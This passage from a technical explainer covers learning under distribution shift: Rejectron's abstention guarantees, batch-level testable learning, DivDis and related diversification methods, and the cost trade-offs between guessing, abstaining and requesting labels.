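- Repeat until no remaining hypothesis disagrees with h on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs.

Suppose h is the animal rule and half the test photos have yellow pixels. Rejectron finds the XOR rule, which disagrees with h on all the photos with yellow pixels, and rejects those photos. If only one test photo in a thousand had a yellow pixel and ε were 1%, Rejectron would stop without rejecting any. The answers on those photos might be wrong, but they would be too few to affect the guarantee.

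The true rule must belong to a set with VC dimension d and must stay the same in testing. With n labelled training inputs and n unlabelled test inputs, the guarantee uses the quantity

ε\* = √( 8d ln(2n)/n ) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron rejects at most a fraction ε\* of inputs from the training distribution and answers wrongly on at most 2ε\* of inputs from the test distribution. For d = 1, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, these limits are about 3.2% and 6.4%. The test distribution can be arbitrary, and in another version of the theorem, an adversary who has seen h picks the test inputs.

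Rejectron can't have a fixed limit on how many test inputs it rejects, because sometimes it should reject all of them, such as when every test photo has a yellow pixel and no training photo does. Its rejection rate on the test distribution exceeds its rate on the training distribution by at most the total variation distance between the two, which is 1 when they have no inputs in common.

Goldwasser and colleagues also show why a learner needs more than training data to decide when to abstain. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters, then built a test set in which half the images were near-copies of a few images that a classifier had misread. SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns from training data when to abstain, had an error rate of 76.78% on this set, but only 0.81% on another set in which half the letters were capitals. Each near-copy looks ordinary by itself and seems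 odd only when the whole batch is examined. A simple method did well on both sets. It trained a second classifier to tell test images from training images, and abstained on those that clearly came from the test set.

Noise makes the guarantee much weaker. If the best rule is wrong on a fraction η of inputs in both training and testing, no learner can always keep both its test error rate and the fraction of training inputs it rejects below √(η/8). When η is 2%, this bound is 5%.

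### Testing the whole batch first

Rejectron repeatedly finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on a set of labelled examples, which can take impractically long even for simple sets of rules. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, looked for faster algorithms by letting the learner reject the whole batch of test inputs. If the learner accepts the batch, its test error must be at most ε. If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it must accept, which prevents it from rejecting every batch. Both conditions must hold with high probability.

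Checking directly that two distributions match can take a number of samples exponential in the number of features. Klivans and colleagues instead compare only the averages of the features, and of products of up to k features, in the training and test data. If any average differs too much, the learner rejects the test data. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and answers with the polynomial's sign. This works for any set of rules that polynomials of degree k can bracket closely from above and below, including small decision trees when the training inputs are uniformly random bits.

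The test covers every feature, so it can reject a batch because an irrelevant one changed. For example, switching the pixel from red to yellow changes its average, so the learner would reject the photos even if the animal rule were true.

For *halfspaces*, rules that label an input by which side of a flat boundary it lies on, Klivans and colleagues found a more selective test. When the boundary passes through the origin, the learner estimates it very precisely from the training data, then checks that few test inputs fall in the narrow zone where the estimate leaves the label uncertain. This resembles answering only where the consistent hypotheses agree, except that the learner makes one decision for the whole batch. For other boundaries, the learner must combine this test with the comparison of averages.

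Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, prove that, for learners that must work with any training distribution, deciding whether to reject a whole batch of test inputs is as hard as deciding which individual inputs to reject, up to a polynomial factor in running time. When a batch learner rejects, it has detected some difference between training and test inputs. Their method uses that difference to divide the inputs into regions and runs the learner again inside them. It ends with regions where the learner accepts, regions that contain almost only training inputs, and regions that contain almost only test inputs. The new learner rejects individual inputs that fall in the last kind of region.

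Earlier work had shown that rejecting single inputs efficiently is at least as hard as learning "or" combinations of "and" rules, a famous problem in learning theory that was still open in May 2026. Because of the equivalence, the same is true of rejecting batches, even when the rules are halfspaces. Efficient algorithms therefore seem to need either assumptions about the training inputs or more information. Klivans, Patel and colleagues show that, for halfspaces, a learner can efficiently learn which inputs to reject if it can ask for the label of any input before it sees the test batch.

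Real data always shift a little, so accepting only when the distributions match exactly is also impractical. *Tolerant* learners must accept small shifts. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that upper and lower bracketing polynomials with a small average gap between them are enough for tolerant learning and for rejecting single inputs. The 2023 method needed a small average squared gap.

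In November 2026, Stavropoulos, in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proposed a better way to score a predictor when labels are noisy. The *shift multiaccuracy error* of a predictor h is the largest value, over all allowed hypotheses f, of

P_test(h ≠ f) − P_train(y ≠ f),

where y is the training label. The score is low if h stays close, on the test inputs, to every hypothesis that did well in training. A learner can estimate it without any test labels.

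Let f be the hypothesis that achieves λ, the lowest total of training and test error from the earlier bound for noisy labels. Wherever h is wrong in testing, either h disagrees with f or f is wrong, so

test error of h ≤ P_test(h ≠ f) + P_test(y ≠ f) ≤ score of h + λ.

The usual guarantee also adds the lowest possible training error. In the earlier example with clerical errors, a score of at most ε therefore lowers the limit from 9% plus ε to 6% plus ε.

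For the red-pixel photos, both rules have zero training error. If all test photos have yellow pixels, any predictor's rates of disagreement with the two rules add up to 1. Its score is therefore at least one half, so the learner has to reject the batch, as it should. Stavropoulos also proves that learning to this standard is at least as hard as ordinary learning with noisy labels, which had not been shown for the earlier definition.

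### Training predictors to disagree

Far too many settings of a neural network's weights fit the training data for researchers to list them all. They can instead train a few networks that fit the same data in different ways and ask for labels on the inputs where the networks' predictions differ.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, do this with a method called DivDis. One network has two or more output layers, called heads, which all learn to predict the training labels. On unlabelled inputs from the new setting, training also pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence, so that one head's answer is little help in predicting another's. Rewarding disagreement alone would let a head give the opposite of another head's answers while using the same feature. A person then labels the few new inputs on which the heads disagree most, and the method keeps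 the head with the most correct answers.

One experiment used photos of waterbirds and landbirds. In training, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, so bird and background predicted the label equally well. The unlabelled photos included all four combinations. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on whichever combination a method handled worst:

| Method, each with two heads or networks | Accuracy on the worst combination |
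|---|---|
| Two networks trained independently | 34.8% |
| Two independent networks, with labels used to choose between them | 36.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

Labels alone barely helped the independent networks, presumably because both had learned much the same rule and neither was a good choice. DivDis normally used 16 labels here, but with four it still beat two other methods that used 128. In another task, which paired pictures of digits with pictures of vehicles, a single label was enough to find the better head.

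DivDis was less successful on photos of celebrities where the misleading feature did not match the label perfectly. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for the best competing method. But that method's accuracy fell to 40.6% without group labels for tuning.

*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) reports a more basic weakness in DivDis and a similar method, which is that their success depends heavily on the mix of unlabelled inputs. DivDis found both the true rule and the misleading one when the misleading feature was right for half of those inputs, but it missed the true rule when the feature usually pointed to the wrong label.

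The red-pixel photos suggest why. If half the unlabelled photos have yellow pixels, the animal rule's answers are independent of the XOR rule's, which is what DivDis trains its heads to produce. If all of them have yellow pixels, the two rules always give opposite answers. Each rule's answer then determines the other's, so training pushes the heads away from this pair, even though it is the pair for which a label is most needed.

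Teney and colleagues use another test of whether two networks rely on different features. They compute how each network's output responds to small changes in every pixel and penalize networks whose responses point in the same direction. A second penalty discourages responses to changes that would not occur in natural images. Without it, the networks reduced the first penalty by relying on different isolated pixels.

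They trained eight networks on their pictures made of four tiles and chose the best one for each tile. After fine-tuning, the chosen networks averaged 84.8% accuracy over four tests, in each of which only one tile predicted the label. Ordinary training averaged 62.5%, and networks trained directly on data like each test's averaged 85.5%. The 84.8% assumes perfect selection. Their experiment with tumour images suggests that selection can require few labelled images, since accuracy on fewer than 1,000 from the new hospital almost perfectly predicted accuracy on the rest.

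### What guessing, abstaining and asking cost

Whether to abstain depends on what a mistake costs. Let a wrong label cost 100, an abstention 1 and a request for a label 5. Suppose only the animal rule and the XOR rule are possible, labels are always right, and the learner gets no feedback unless it asks. One label then settles the matter for all later photos. The expected total costs are:

| Choice | 1,000 to 1 for the animal rule, one yellow-pixel photo | 1,000 to 1, 100 such photos | Even odds, one photo | Even odds, 100 photos |
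|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess "animal rule" | 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Abstain | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Ask once, then answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Guessing, abstaining and asking for a label each have the lowest penalty in at least one column. For a single photo, guessing is better than abstaining when the chance of error is below 1/100, which is the penalty for abstaining divided by the penalty for a mistake. Asking becomes worthwhile when the label will be useful for many later photos. Noisy labels would increase the total penalty for asking, because the learner might need several of them to overturn its default.

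The odds in this calculation come from the learner's prior, so a learner that weighs penalties needs a default even to decide when to abstain. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes "knows what it knows" as the special case in which the penalty for a mistake is infinite and the penalty for abstaining is finite. In that case the odds no longer matter, and the learner abstains unless it has ruled out every rival answer.

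Such caution can make a learner abstain very often. Suppose there are n features, and the true rule answers "yes" only if certain ones are all present. A learner that guesses "no" when unsure, and is told about its mistakes, makes at most n + 1 of them. Li and colleagues point out that a learner that must never be wrong may have to say "don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times. For n = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes against about a million abstentions. If mistakes do little harm and someone reports them promptly, guessing is the better policy.

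Abstaining may also harm some groups more than others. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a system trained mostly on one group of people may withhold answers from everyone else. Their example is commercial programs that classified gender from photos and were highly inaccurate on dark-skinned faces, probably because their training photos showed mostly light-skinned people. In such cases they recommend collecting more varied training data, even at greater expense, or not using machine learning at all.
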